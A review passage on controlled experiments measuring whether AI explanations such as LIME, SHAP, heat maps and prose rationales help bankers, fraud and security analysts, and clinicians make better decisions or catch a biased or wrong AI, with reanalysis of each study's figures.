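In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The bankers decided whom to lend to in a game much like Bauer's, and earned what the borrower paid back.

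One group decided without AI. A second had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The third had a "fair" AI that was given neither characteristic. Both AIs came with explanations derived from LIME, shown as plus and minus signs beside each characteristic. Because the study had no group with an AI but no explanations, it can't show whether the explanations made oversight better or worse.

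The experiment does show that visible reasons aren't enough to stop people from following a biased AI. Professionals using the generic AI could see a double plus beside "male" and a double minus beside "female", and the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They still followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. Those deciding alone had favoured women over men. The generic AI turned this into a bias against women and added one against Italians, while the fair AI removed the gender bias but not the preference for Germans.

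The professionals didn't follow either AI closely. When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always choosing the applicant the AI graded higher. In interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The researchers' longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases, which would be more direct than expecting them to infer discrimination from the signs beside each applicant.

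### Profit, fairness and accuracy

These experiments used different measures of a good lending decision. Cau and Spano counted a decision as correct if it matched the accept-or-reject label in a public set of 614 applications, even if that label reflected prejudice. The FCA's researchers judged decisions against their own prediction of missed payments. In Chan's main experiment, the AI's recommendation was the profitable one, so every override for the sake of fairness reduced profit.

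The measures can give conflicting results even when the outcomes are known. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans, and 80 in each group would repay. A repaid loan earns the lender €500 and a default costs €5,000. Loan officers learn from the explanations that the score penalises group B, so they approve more of its members.

| | Score only | Score and reasons |
|---|---|---|
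| Group A approved: repay / default | 70 / 5 | 70 / 5 |
| Group B approved: repay / default | 50 / 2 | 68 / 7 |
| Correct decisions | 76.5% | 83% |
| Good borrowers refused: A / B | 12.5% / 37.5% | 12.5% / 15% |
| Profit | €25,000 | €9,000 |

The explanations improve accuracy and nearly close the gap between the groups, but the lender loses €16,000. A researcher who measured only profit would conclude that the explanations did harm. The lender could instead remove the protected characteristics from the model, but this may also reduce accuracy. In Gaudeul and colleagues' lending task, the generic AI was right 91.7% of the time and the fair AI 84.5%. Both figures may be too high because there was no separate test set.

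The three goals don't always conflict. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made both more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI. But a lender would struggle to see such gains in its own records, because it learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. In the example, it would see defaults rise from seven to twelve and 18 more loans repaid. It wouldn't know that officers would have refused those 18 borrowers on the score alone unless it had recorded what they would have decided without the reasons.

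## Controlled experiments with fraud and security analysts

Two studies of payment fraud compared a score alone with an explained score among professionals, which none of the lending experiments did. Both studies used the same three analysts at the same online retailer, who decided on payments in the review band, like the one for the €412 tablet.

### Three analysts and 1,300 payments

Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. They used 1,300 real payments from the retailer's review band in November 2019, chosen so that half were fraudulent.

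The analysts reviewed the first 200 payments with only the purchase details and customer history. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the last 900, they also saw a plain-language list of the six features that had moved the score most, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for models built from decision trees, each generated 300 of these lists.

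The analysts decided 62.0% of payments correctly when they saw only the payment details, and 51.0%, barely better than chance, when they also saw the score. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 56.5% (TreeInterpreter) and 59.7% (SHAP). But the score cut the average decision time from 60 seconds to 45, and with explanations the average was between 43 and 50 seconds.

Explanations therefore seem to have offset much of the harm done by the score, but the evidence is weak. No method's gain over the score alone was statistically significant. The three methods together average 58.3%, seven points above the score alone, and with only 200 score-only payments, a gap that size is near the limit of what chance could produce. If the analysts happened to do badly on those 200, any condition that followed would have looked like an improvement.

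The study also found that explanation methods disagreed about which features mattered in a model in commercial use. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features on average, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME drew on just 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90% of its lists. The analysts liked LIME least, perhaps because its explanations were repetitive. Yet the analysts agreed with each other most often when they used it, although only about an eighth of the payments went to all three.

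### A more realistic repeat

Half of the payments in the 2021 study were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the real review band. Analysts used to the lower rate will approve too many payments in such a sample, and these analysts caught only 25% to 36% of the fraud. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), using the real fraud rate and making several other changes. They kept the same analysts, retailer and three explanation methods, but used payments the analysts had not seen.

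| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud among the payments | 50% | 15% |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Payments per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with each method | 500 |
| Sham explanations | None | Random reasons and irrelevant reasons |
| Main measures | Accuracy and time | Money lost and time |
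| Analysts' ratings | Only after explanations | In every condition |

The retailer's model scores payments from 0 to 1,000. The software approves those below 500, about 82% of the total, and declines those above 617, about 3%. Analysts review the payments in between, plus some that special rules pick out.

### Counting money instead of errors

At a fraud rate of 15%, someone who approves everything is 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition of the 2024 study. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, the money lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

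*regret = Σ (loss from each wrong decision) ÷ Σ (value of each honest payment)*

A legitimate payment of value *v* is worth 4*v* to the retailer, because it brings in *v* now and an estimated 3*v* in later purchases. A wrongly declined customer has an estimated 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning, so the expected loss is 0.5*v* + 0.1 × 3*v*, or 0.8*v*. A missed fraud costs 3*v*, which covers the refund, the lost goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

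Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) explain these values in a longer early version of the paper with almost the same title. Customers made an average of 2.3 further purchases in a year, which suggested a long-term value of about three. The researchers drew on the analysts' opinions to set the cost of a missed fraud and the chance of losing a customer for good. They couldn't tell from the data how many declined customers pay with another card, so the 50% is a guess. They report that their findings held when they varied these values.

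Suppose three reviewers each decide 100 payments of €100, of which 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × €400, or €34,000.

| Reviewer | Honest payments declined | Frauds missed | Accuracy | Money lost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 15 | 85% | €4,500 | 13.2% |
| Strict | 10 | 8 | 82% | €800 + €2,400 = €3,200 | 9.4% |
| Lenient | 4 | 10 | 86% | €320 + €3,000 = €3,320 | 9.8% |

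The strict reviewer is the least accurate of the three but loses the least money. With these costs, declining a payment loses less on average than approving it when the chance of fraud is above 21% (0.8/3.8). The size of the payment matters too, since missing one fraudulent €2,000 order costs as much as missing 20 of these smaller ones.

The measure counts escalated payments as correctly decided, because a senior analyst can phone the customer or check their online presence. Escalation adds ten minutes to the decision time.

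### No gain from the reasons

| Shown with the payment | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Fraud caught, 2024 | Regret, 2024 | Average time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 s |
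| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Score and random reasons | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant reasons | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 s |

In the 2024 study, explanations did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or the share of payments escalated compared with the score alone. SHAP explanations slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter explanations by about 14, and both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for each analyst's speed and the payment's value. Analysts also took six seconds longer with LIME, but that difference could be due to chance.

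The score alone made the analysts faster and more accurate, but it barely changed regret. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from declining fewer honest customers, and declining an honest customer costs less than missing a fraud. The analysts caught about half of the fraud with or without the score.

The change in fraud rate doesn't explain why the score reduced accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2024. If the 2021 error rates applied to a sample with 15% fraud, accuracy would be 77% with the payment details alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations, so the score would still look harmful and the explanations helpful. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that an unnatural share of fraud may have changed how the analysts judged each payment. More simply, the 2021 score-only result may have been due to chance in a small sample, and the 2024 result, from a larger sample, makes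 that more likely.

The studies disagree more about the score than about explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier study by Jesus and colleagues as finding that explanations produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues reported no significant gain over the score alone. The gain in the earlier study was encouraging but uncertain, and it disappeared in the 2024 study.

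### Random and irrelevant reasons

Both kinds of sham explanation had the same format as the real ones, with red and green assigned at random. The random reasons were real features of the model, chosen regardless of their effect on the score, so they usually looked sensible. The irrelevant reasons were true but useless facts, such as the card number ending in 4 or the address containing "ave".

Analysts' results with random or irrelevant explanations were not measurably different from their results with real ones. Regret was 9.0% with random reasons and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, compared with 9.7% to 11.6% for the real methods. In the hotel-review experiment, random highlighting raised accuracy almost as much as real highlighting did, but neither the real nor the fake explanations helped the analysts here.

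The analysts rated the information on the screen much lower with sham reasons than with real ones, and lower even than when they had no score. They still didn't escalate more payments, although that was the obvious response to poor information.

Real explanations made the analysts more confident. They gave the top rating, "I'm sure", to 12% of their decisions with the details alone and 24% with the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that this share rose to 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME also had the highest regret, though the difference in regret could be due to chance. The same three analysts had liked LIME least in the earlier study.

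The reported average times were shorter with random reasons than with SHAP, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the random ones. But these averages include a ten-minute penalty for each escalation, and the analysts escalated 3.2% of payments with SHAP and 1.2% with random reasons. Without the penalty, they apparently spent about as long with random reasons (49 seconds) as with SHAP (48 seconds), compared with about 53 seconds with irrelevant reasons and 38 with the score alone.

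The score saved 28 seconds per payment, of which about 22 came from fewer escalations and only about six from faster decisions by the analysts themselves.

### What three analysts can and cannot settle

The study included all the analysts available for the retailer's system, so its results describe that team well but are a much weaker guide to a fraud desk with 50 people of mixed experience. The margin of error is also wide, because each condition had only 500 payments. At a fraud rate of 15%, about 75 of those were fraudulent, so explanations could have raised or lowered regret by two percentage points without the study detecting it.

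Because there were so few analysts, all of them went through the conditions in the same order: details, score, SHAP and the other methods, then the sham reasons. This mixes the effects of each condition with those of practice and boredom. Practice normally makes people faster, so the slowdown after the score-only stage is more convincing, but practice could also have hidden some harm to the quality of decisions. Growing familiarity with the task might explain part of the rise in confidence, but not all of it, because confidence fell again with the sham reasons.

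Analysts caught 49% of fraud with the score and around 40% with explanations, a result that is harder to interpret. They declined fewer payments in most of the explanation conditions. But the drop in fraud caught was just as large with random reasons, so it may have come from something that changed over the weeks of the experiment, and is less likely to have come from the content of the reasons.

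Both studies cover only the review band, where the model's reasons tend to conflict. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that reasons may be clearer for very high or very low scores, as when a hospital identifies the patients at greatest risk. Both studies also tested only feature attributions, so other kinds of explanation, such as counterfactuals or similar past cases, might work better.

The analysts also received no feedback during the experiment. In interviews, they said they normally learn from reviews of their mistakes, and over several months they might have learned when a list of reasons deserves attention. They wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the relevant details came first. This would reduce the time they spend searching without giving them more to read.

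Feedzai employees helped write both papers. Feedzai sells fraud-detection software and would presumably have preferred to find that explanations work, which makes the negative result more credible.

### Replacing the analysts with a program

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, asked whether a simulation could have predicted this result without taking up the analysts' time. For each condition, they trained a program to detect fraud from the information the analysts had seen: the payment details, the score and any explanation. The program learned from 1,000 payments and then made decisions on another 500. If the explanations contained usable evidence of fraud beyond the details and the score, the program should have lost less money when it had them.

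| Shown | Program's regret (90% interval) | Analysts' regret (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 9.7% (4.7–12.7) | 9.2% (6.8–11.2) |
| Score and SHAP | 8.1% (5.2–10.5) | 9.7% (7.8–11.6) |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% (5.4–8.7) | 10.0% (8.1–11.9) |
| Score and LIME | 10.3% (6.1–13.1) | 11.6% (8.7–14.5) |

The intervals overlap heavily, so no explanation method clearly beat the score alone for either the program or the people. (Martin and colleagues calculated 9.2% for the analysts' score-only regret, where the original study had 8.9%, probably because they processed the data slightly differently.)

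The match between the program and the analysts is weaker confirmation than it appears. In theory, explanations help only by making up for human limits such as inattention, and a well-trained program has few of these. The program also predicted the analysts' individual decisions no better than the raw risk score did. Such a simulation could spare a company from testing explanations that contain no useful information, but it can't show whether an explanation helps a tired analyst notice useful information.

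Martin and colleagues also tested the program without the payment details, giving it only the score and six reasons. Its regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter, rising from 7.1% to 7.2%, but rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. A screen with six facts instead of more than a hundred would be much quicker to read, but nobody has tested it on analysts. The shorter screen would also remove the information they need to notice what the model has missed.

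### Phishing emails and plausible wrong verdicts

Security analysts similarly have to find the few real attacks among the mostly harmless emails that employees report as suspicious. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that judges these emails and writes a short rationale for each verdict.

The trial involved 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, with pay that depended on speed and accuracy. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

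- 52 controls saw the emails in random order and had no AI help.
- 56 saw the emails the AI considered malicious first, along with its verdicts. Its rationale for each was in a text file among the evidence. They also learned that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
- 59 saw the emails in the AI's order but didn't know that an AI was involved.

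The AI had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes by reversing the verdict and substituting a rationale that suited the email. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the rationale from a genuine one. Each analyst's queue contained one planted false alarm and one malicious email marked as safe.

| AI's verdict | Wrong decisions with verdicts and rationales | Wrong decisions by controls |
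|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 12% | 18% |
| Not malicious, correctly | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

The last row shows severe overreliance. Analysts working alone missed 17% of these malicious emails, while those who saw the AI wrongly clear them missed 46%. The AI's correct clearances cut false alarms from 35% to 14%.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful missed attacks are compared with false alarms. Suppose the AI labels 1,000 emails as harmless and is right about 950 of them. Its verdicts and rationales then prevent about 200 false alarms and cause the analysts to miss 14 or 15 more attacks. The analysts make far fewer errors in total, but the employer is worse off if a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. The trial gave four points for correctly identifying an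 attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email, so the AI helped by that standard. A company that has recently suffered a serious email attack might give missed attacks more weight.

The trial also can't rule out substantial overreliance on the AI's "malicious" verdicts. Bono concludes that analysts don't accept these verdicts without checking, and those with AI help did spend 53% more time on malicious emails than the controls. They weren't significantly more likely to accept a false alarm, but each analyst saw only one, and the six-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of almost 20 points.

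The trial also can't show whether the rationales contributed to the harm. No group saw verdicts without rationales, and the group unaware of the AI saw neither. People might have followed a "not malicious" verdict alone just as readily. The planted rationales may also have been more misleading than real ones, since Bono chose them to avoid obvious conflicts with the email. When the AI makes a real mistake, its rationale might include a detail that reveals it.

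Microsoft's headline results, 6.5 times as many attacks found per minute and a 77% improvement in a combined measure of accuracy, are based on the assumption that the AI closes every email it considers harmless without human review and makes no mistakes. If 20% of emails are malicious, 80% of the AI's "malicious" verdicts are right and it detects 80% of attacks, the 6.5 figure falls to 3.1. Bono estimates that most of the productivity gain came from shortening the queue, and 13% to 22% from analysts' knowledge of the AI, including its verdicts and rationales.

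Bono uses the overreliance result to defend this automatic closing, which is the product's default. He argues that if analysts mostly agree with the AI's clearances, there is little point in paying them to look. But automatic closing would catch none of the wrongly cleared attacks, while analysts caught 54% of them with AI help and 83% without the verdicts. A company could instead have analysts check a sample of cleared emails with the verdict and rationale hidden, although this would take up some of the time the AI saves.

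### Other security experiments

A larger study of blocking malicious web domains had similar results to the retailer experiments. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) studied 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge. Explanations didn't improve performance or increase reported workload, and participants who received them trusted the AI less afterwards. Participants' comments suggest that they had their own criteria for a suspicious domain, and that seeing where the AI drew its boundaries could make them doubt it.

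The retailer's analysts, by contrast, became more confident in their own decisions when given explanations. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerned trust in the AI, because an expert who disagrees with the AI's reasons may feel surer of their own judgement. Decisions did not improve in either case.

Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, describe how security staff shift their attention from the warning signal to the AI's explanation of it. Their study wasn't a controlled experiment, but this shift would help explain why analysts may spend longer on a case without making a better decision.

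A small experiment from the security company Palo Alto Networks found the opposite. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classified simulated alerts with an AI's recommendation and four styles of explanation.

| Shown with the recommendation | Accuracy | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
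| AI's confidence only | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Prose rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with further reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The gains of 13 and 17 points in the last two rows are large, and the confidence display is a reasonable stand-in for a score-only condition. But each person judged only four alerts per style, and Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If the AI was nearly always right, anything that persuaded people to follow its recommendations would have raised accuracy.

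The explanations may also have contained new facts. One example explanation in the paper is that an alert would have had lower priority "if the source IP were not in a known threat list". Being on a threat list is strong evidence of an attack, and Rajhans doesn't list it among the alert details, so some of the gain may have come from that fact. Rajhans also observed that novices sometimes accepted the prose rationales uncritically, and describes the results as preliminary.

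*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) also reports a gain, but from a different kind of help, an assistant that selects which details of a network alert are worth looking at. The assistant learned this from simulated analysts because records of real investigations are scarce. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion-detection system before, classified alerts into six types. They got 86.5% right with only the assistant's selection on the screen, compared with 65.4% with all 83 or so details, and took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187.

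Participants saw SHAP explanations whether they had the full set of details or only the selection, so adding explanations can't account for the improvement, which probably came from having less to read. This supports the retailer analysts' suggestion to use explanations to reorganise the screen, and fits the theory that directing attention can help a reviewer who would otherwise skim.

The evidence is thin, however. Each participant judged four alerts per condition, and the improvement was 11 more correct decisions out of 52. Seven of those 11 came from a single kind of alert, a hard false alarm that nobody had recognised when all the details were shown. When participants could switch between the selection and the full set, accuracy fell back to 65.4%. That condition always came last, so tiredness may explain the drop, but some participants also seemed unsure what to do when the two views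 suggested different answers. An experienced analyst would want the full set available, and might have the knowledge to use it well.

### Money-laundering investigators

Money laundering investigators have more use for written reasons than most reviewers, because they usually have to justify their conclusions in writing. But none of the studies covered here isolates the effect of explanations on their decisions, and there may be no published experiment that does.

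The closest study is a live trial in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which describes a system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. Three full-time analysts used the system for a month. It ranked accounts and wrote a narrative for each alert. The researchers compared the whole system with five older rule-based reports, so any improvement could have come from better detection alone. The analysts said the narratives drew their attention to warning signs outside the transactions that they "may not typically monitor", which suggests that part of the benefit was new information.

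Torres and colleagues argue that their system's cited evidence should reduce investigators' mental effort and make their decisions more consistent, but they tested the system's output rather than the investigators. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) draws on interviews with staff, which can show what staff want from explanations but not whether explanations improve their decisions.

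An experiment would be feasible even though banks seldom learn for certain whether a suspicious customer was laundering money. Researchers could build files with known answers, as Torres and colleagues did for their software, and give investigators the same documents with either an alert score alone or a score and a narrative. Some narratives would have to support the wrong conclusion convincingly, as the planted rationales did in the phishing trial, because if the AI is always right, researchers can't tell which investigators check the reasons and which just believe them.

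## Controlled experiments with clinicians

To test whether clinicians check an AI's reasons, researchers need an AI that sometimes gives visibly bad ones. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan built one for a trial published in 2023. The trial had more participants than any of the fraud or security experiments and included a score-only condition, which the phishing trial lacked.

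### A biased model with its bias on display

The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged separately whether each of three conditions was a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition). Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

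Each clinician saw nine cases, according to The Hospitalist, a news magazine for hospital doctors. Two came without AI as a baseline, one came with advice from an imaginary colleague, and six came with an AI model's ratings. Three of those six used a standard model, and three used a deliberately biased one. 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see heat maps with the ratings, and the other 231 saw the ratings alone.

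The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high pneumonia rating to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to estimate age from X-rays, then presented its output as a rating for pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bones, whose density falls with age. In Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, describes another biased model, which linked heart failure to being overweight. Its heat map highlighted body fat.

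Clinicians working alone got 73.0% of judgements right. The table shows the change in accuracy with each kind of help, in percentage points.

| AI model | Rating only | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased ratings lowered accuracy to 61.7%, mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have. Heat maps recovered about two points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they might have recovered more than half of the loss or none of it. It is clearer that clinicians who could see the bias still did much worse than they had without AI. With the standard model, accuracy was 1.5 points higher when clinicians saw heat maps, a difference that is also too small to distinguish from chance.

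### Why the evidence of bias didn't help

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had thought the bad heat maps were obvious and expected clinicians to notice them and stop relying on the ratings. In the University of Michigan article, she says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

With the pneumonia model, the clinician has to notice that the heat map's colour lies on bone, infer that the model used bone to produce its rating, realise that bone indicates age, not infection, and conclude that the rating is nearly worthless for this patient. The heat map helps only with the first step. A sentence such as "this rating is high because the patient looks old" would cover most of the other steps, but heat maps show only where a model detected something, not what it detected.

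Even a clinician who notices the colour on the bones can still trust the rating, because heat maps often look imprecise and it's reasonable to suspect that only the colouring is slightly off. Each clinician also saw the standard model, whose maps marked sensible areas, and this may have made an odd map easier to excuse.

A clinician who dismisses the rating may still be influenced by it. After reading that pneumonia is likely, for example, a clinician may find signs of it in an ambiguous X-ray. A clinician who dismisses the rating must also make the diagnosis unaided, and unaided clinicians are 73% accurate on average.

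Specialists might have done better. The Hospitalist notes that the participants were clinicians who make treatment decisions, and that others might understand the maps more fully. The participants were also younger than average and answered a web survey without examining a patient. But these clinicians are the people who would use such a model on a ward, and the errors were far cruder than most a hospital would see in practice. If expert knowledge lets people catch a model's mistakes through its explanations, the effect should have been easy to see in this trial.

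### Prose that persuades, right or wrong

Unlike a heat map, which clinicians must interpret themselves, a prose explanation gives reasons for a particular answer. Khanna and colleagues tested the effect of such explanations on 257 medical students in China. Each student answered 15 exam questions that described a patient and asked for the best of five medicines. Students divided 100% among the five options, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then divided it again. About half also read GPT-4o's explanation. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, and the students had scored 61.7% on a separate test of the same kind.

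"Accuracy" here means the probability that a student placed on the right medicine after seeing the advice.

| AI's advice | Student's first choice | Advice only | Advice and explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.9 |
| **Right** | **All** | **87.4%** | **93.7%** | **+6.3** |
| Wrong | Right | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
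| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |
| **Wrong** | **All** | **14.3%** | **9.4%** | **−4.9** |

Explanations raised students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. With advice that is right 73% of the time, the net effect is a gain of 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). At these rates, explanations would lower accuracy only if the AI were right less than 44% of the time. Nearly all of the effect comes from questions that either the student or the AI, but not both, got right at first. On those questions, the explanations moved students towards the AI's answer by about 14 points, whether or not the AI was right.

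Khanna and colleagues explain this with a formula for how strongly a student believes in the AI's choice after seeing it:

*belief = 0.73·p·w ÷ (0.73·p·w + 0.0675·(1 − p))*

Here *p* is the student's prior belief in that option, 0.73 is the AI's accuracy, and 0.0675 is the chance that the AI picks a given one of the four wrong options. The explanation's persuasive weight, *w*, equals 1 when there is no explanation and rises with how good the explanation seems and how easily the student is swayed.

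Suppose a student gives atorvastatin a 30% chance and the AI then recommends it. With no explanation, the student should raise that estimate to 82%. An explanation that doubles the weight raises it to 90%, which would be correct only if the AI were 84% accurate. On average, *w* is the same whether the AI is right or wrong.

Khanna and colleagues used the formula in reverse to calculate the AI accuracy implied by the students' reactions. With advice alone, the implied accuracy was 83.9% when the AI was right and 75.8% when it was wrong. Explanations raised these figures to 88.2% and 79.2%. The increases are similar, which fits the model, but fairly small. The paper's headline result is that students treated the explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was, but 10.9 points of that excess trust also occurred with advice alone.

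Explanations also made the students more confident. On a scale from 0.2 (no idea) to 1 (certain), their confidence rose from 0.890 to 0.922 when the AI was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong.

Some students saw one recommendation, and others saw the AI's two leading options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues expected the probabilities to make students more cautious about explanations, but explanations of wrong advice lowered performance by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 without, a gap that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities with an explanation still put more on the right medicine than those who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (11.6% compared with 7.3%). Part of that advantage may come from seeing a second option, which was sometimes the right one.

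No group did better than the AI. The best group, which received a single recommendation with an explanation, averaged 72.1%. Students could have scored about 73% by relying entirely on the AI's first choice.

The participants were medical students in their fourth to sixth year, though the paper often calls them physicians. They answered exam questions, which have one right answer and no missing information. The explanations contained medical facts that the questions didn't, such as target cholesterol levels, so some of the gain may have come from reminding students of facts they had forgotten. A practising doctor would already know most of these facts.

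### Showing explanations selectively

A hospital might gain by showing only some explanations if they improve decisions when the AI's advice is good and worsen them when it is bad. Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations either only when the AI is more than 85% confident or only to less competent users. They report gains of 4.4 and 4.7 points respectively, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything, and conclude that regulators should stop requiring explanations in every case.

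The comparison is flawed, because the larger gains apply only to the decisions that come with an explanation. The other decisions gain nothing.

| Rule | Gain per explained decision | Share of decisions explained | Gain across all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always explain | 3.3 points | 100% | 3.3 points |
| Explain when the AI is confident | 4.4 points | 52% | 2.3 points |
| Explain to less competent users | 4.7 points | 50% | 2.4 points |

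Both selective rules therefore do worse than explaining everything. (The paper's estimates of economic value have a separate problem. Its stated inputs, 500 million diagnoses a year and $11,000 per error, give about $182 billion for universal explanations, 100 times the figure it reports.)

Withholding an explanation helps only where explanations do more harm than good, and this experiment found few such cases. In the quarter of decisions where students' first answers were most accurate, explanations raised accuracy by 4.2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 10.0 points when it was wrong. At 73% AI accuracy, that is a net gain of 0.4 points. (The paper lists a loss of 2.0, which doesn't follow from those figures.) Explanations did reduce net accuracy among students who were competent but unsure of themselves, but the loss was only 0.7 points, too small to justify a policy of withholding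 them.

The confidence rule also depends on the AI being more accurate when it is more confident. When GPT-4o was more than 85% confident, it was right 74.4% of the time, barely more often than usual. A better-calibrated model would make the rule only slightly more attractive, because even on questions where the AI was right only 40% of the time, explanations with these effects would lower clinicians' accuracy by 0.4 points. In such cases, a hospital would do better to withhold the AI's advice as well as the explanation.

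Clinicians may choose to read explanations only when they disagree with the AI. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 interview study about HIV care, one clinician expected to use explanations of risk predictions this way. That habit would save time and concentrate reading on the cases where Khanna and colleagues found the largest effects. But persuading clinicians helps only if the AI is right in most disagreements. The students' results imply that when either the student or the AI was right, but not both, it was the AI about four times in five. That share might be much lower with specialists. The habit also wouldn't help when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake.

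### Where heat maps helped

The strongest evidence for explanations comes from two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, factory workers at Siemens inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100, and a random half also saw a heat map, which made for a fair comparison with the score alone.

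The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective products (or X-rays with lesions) that people identified and the share of sound products (or X-rays without lesions) that they passed.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
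| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory experiment, workers with heat maps followed correct scores more often and wrong scores less often than workers who saw only the scores, as designers of explanations hope. They took no longer over each image. Their balanced accuracy slightly exceeded the AI's 95.6%, and 73% of them beat the AI. This suggests that workers and AI together did better than either would alone, though the experiment had no group working without AI to confirm it.

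The likely reason is that workers could check the heat map against a picture of a faultless product. The map marked where a component might be missing or faulty, and if the part was there and looked right, the score was wrong. This is similar to tracing a route drawn through a maze, and it supports the verification account with evidence from a real job.

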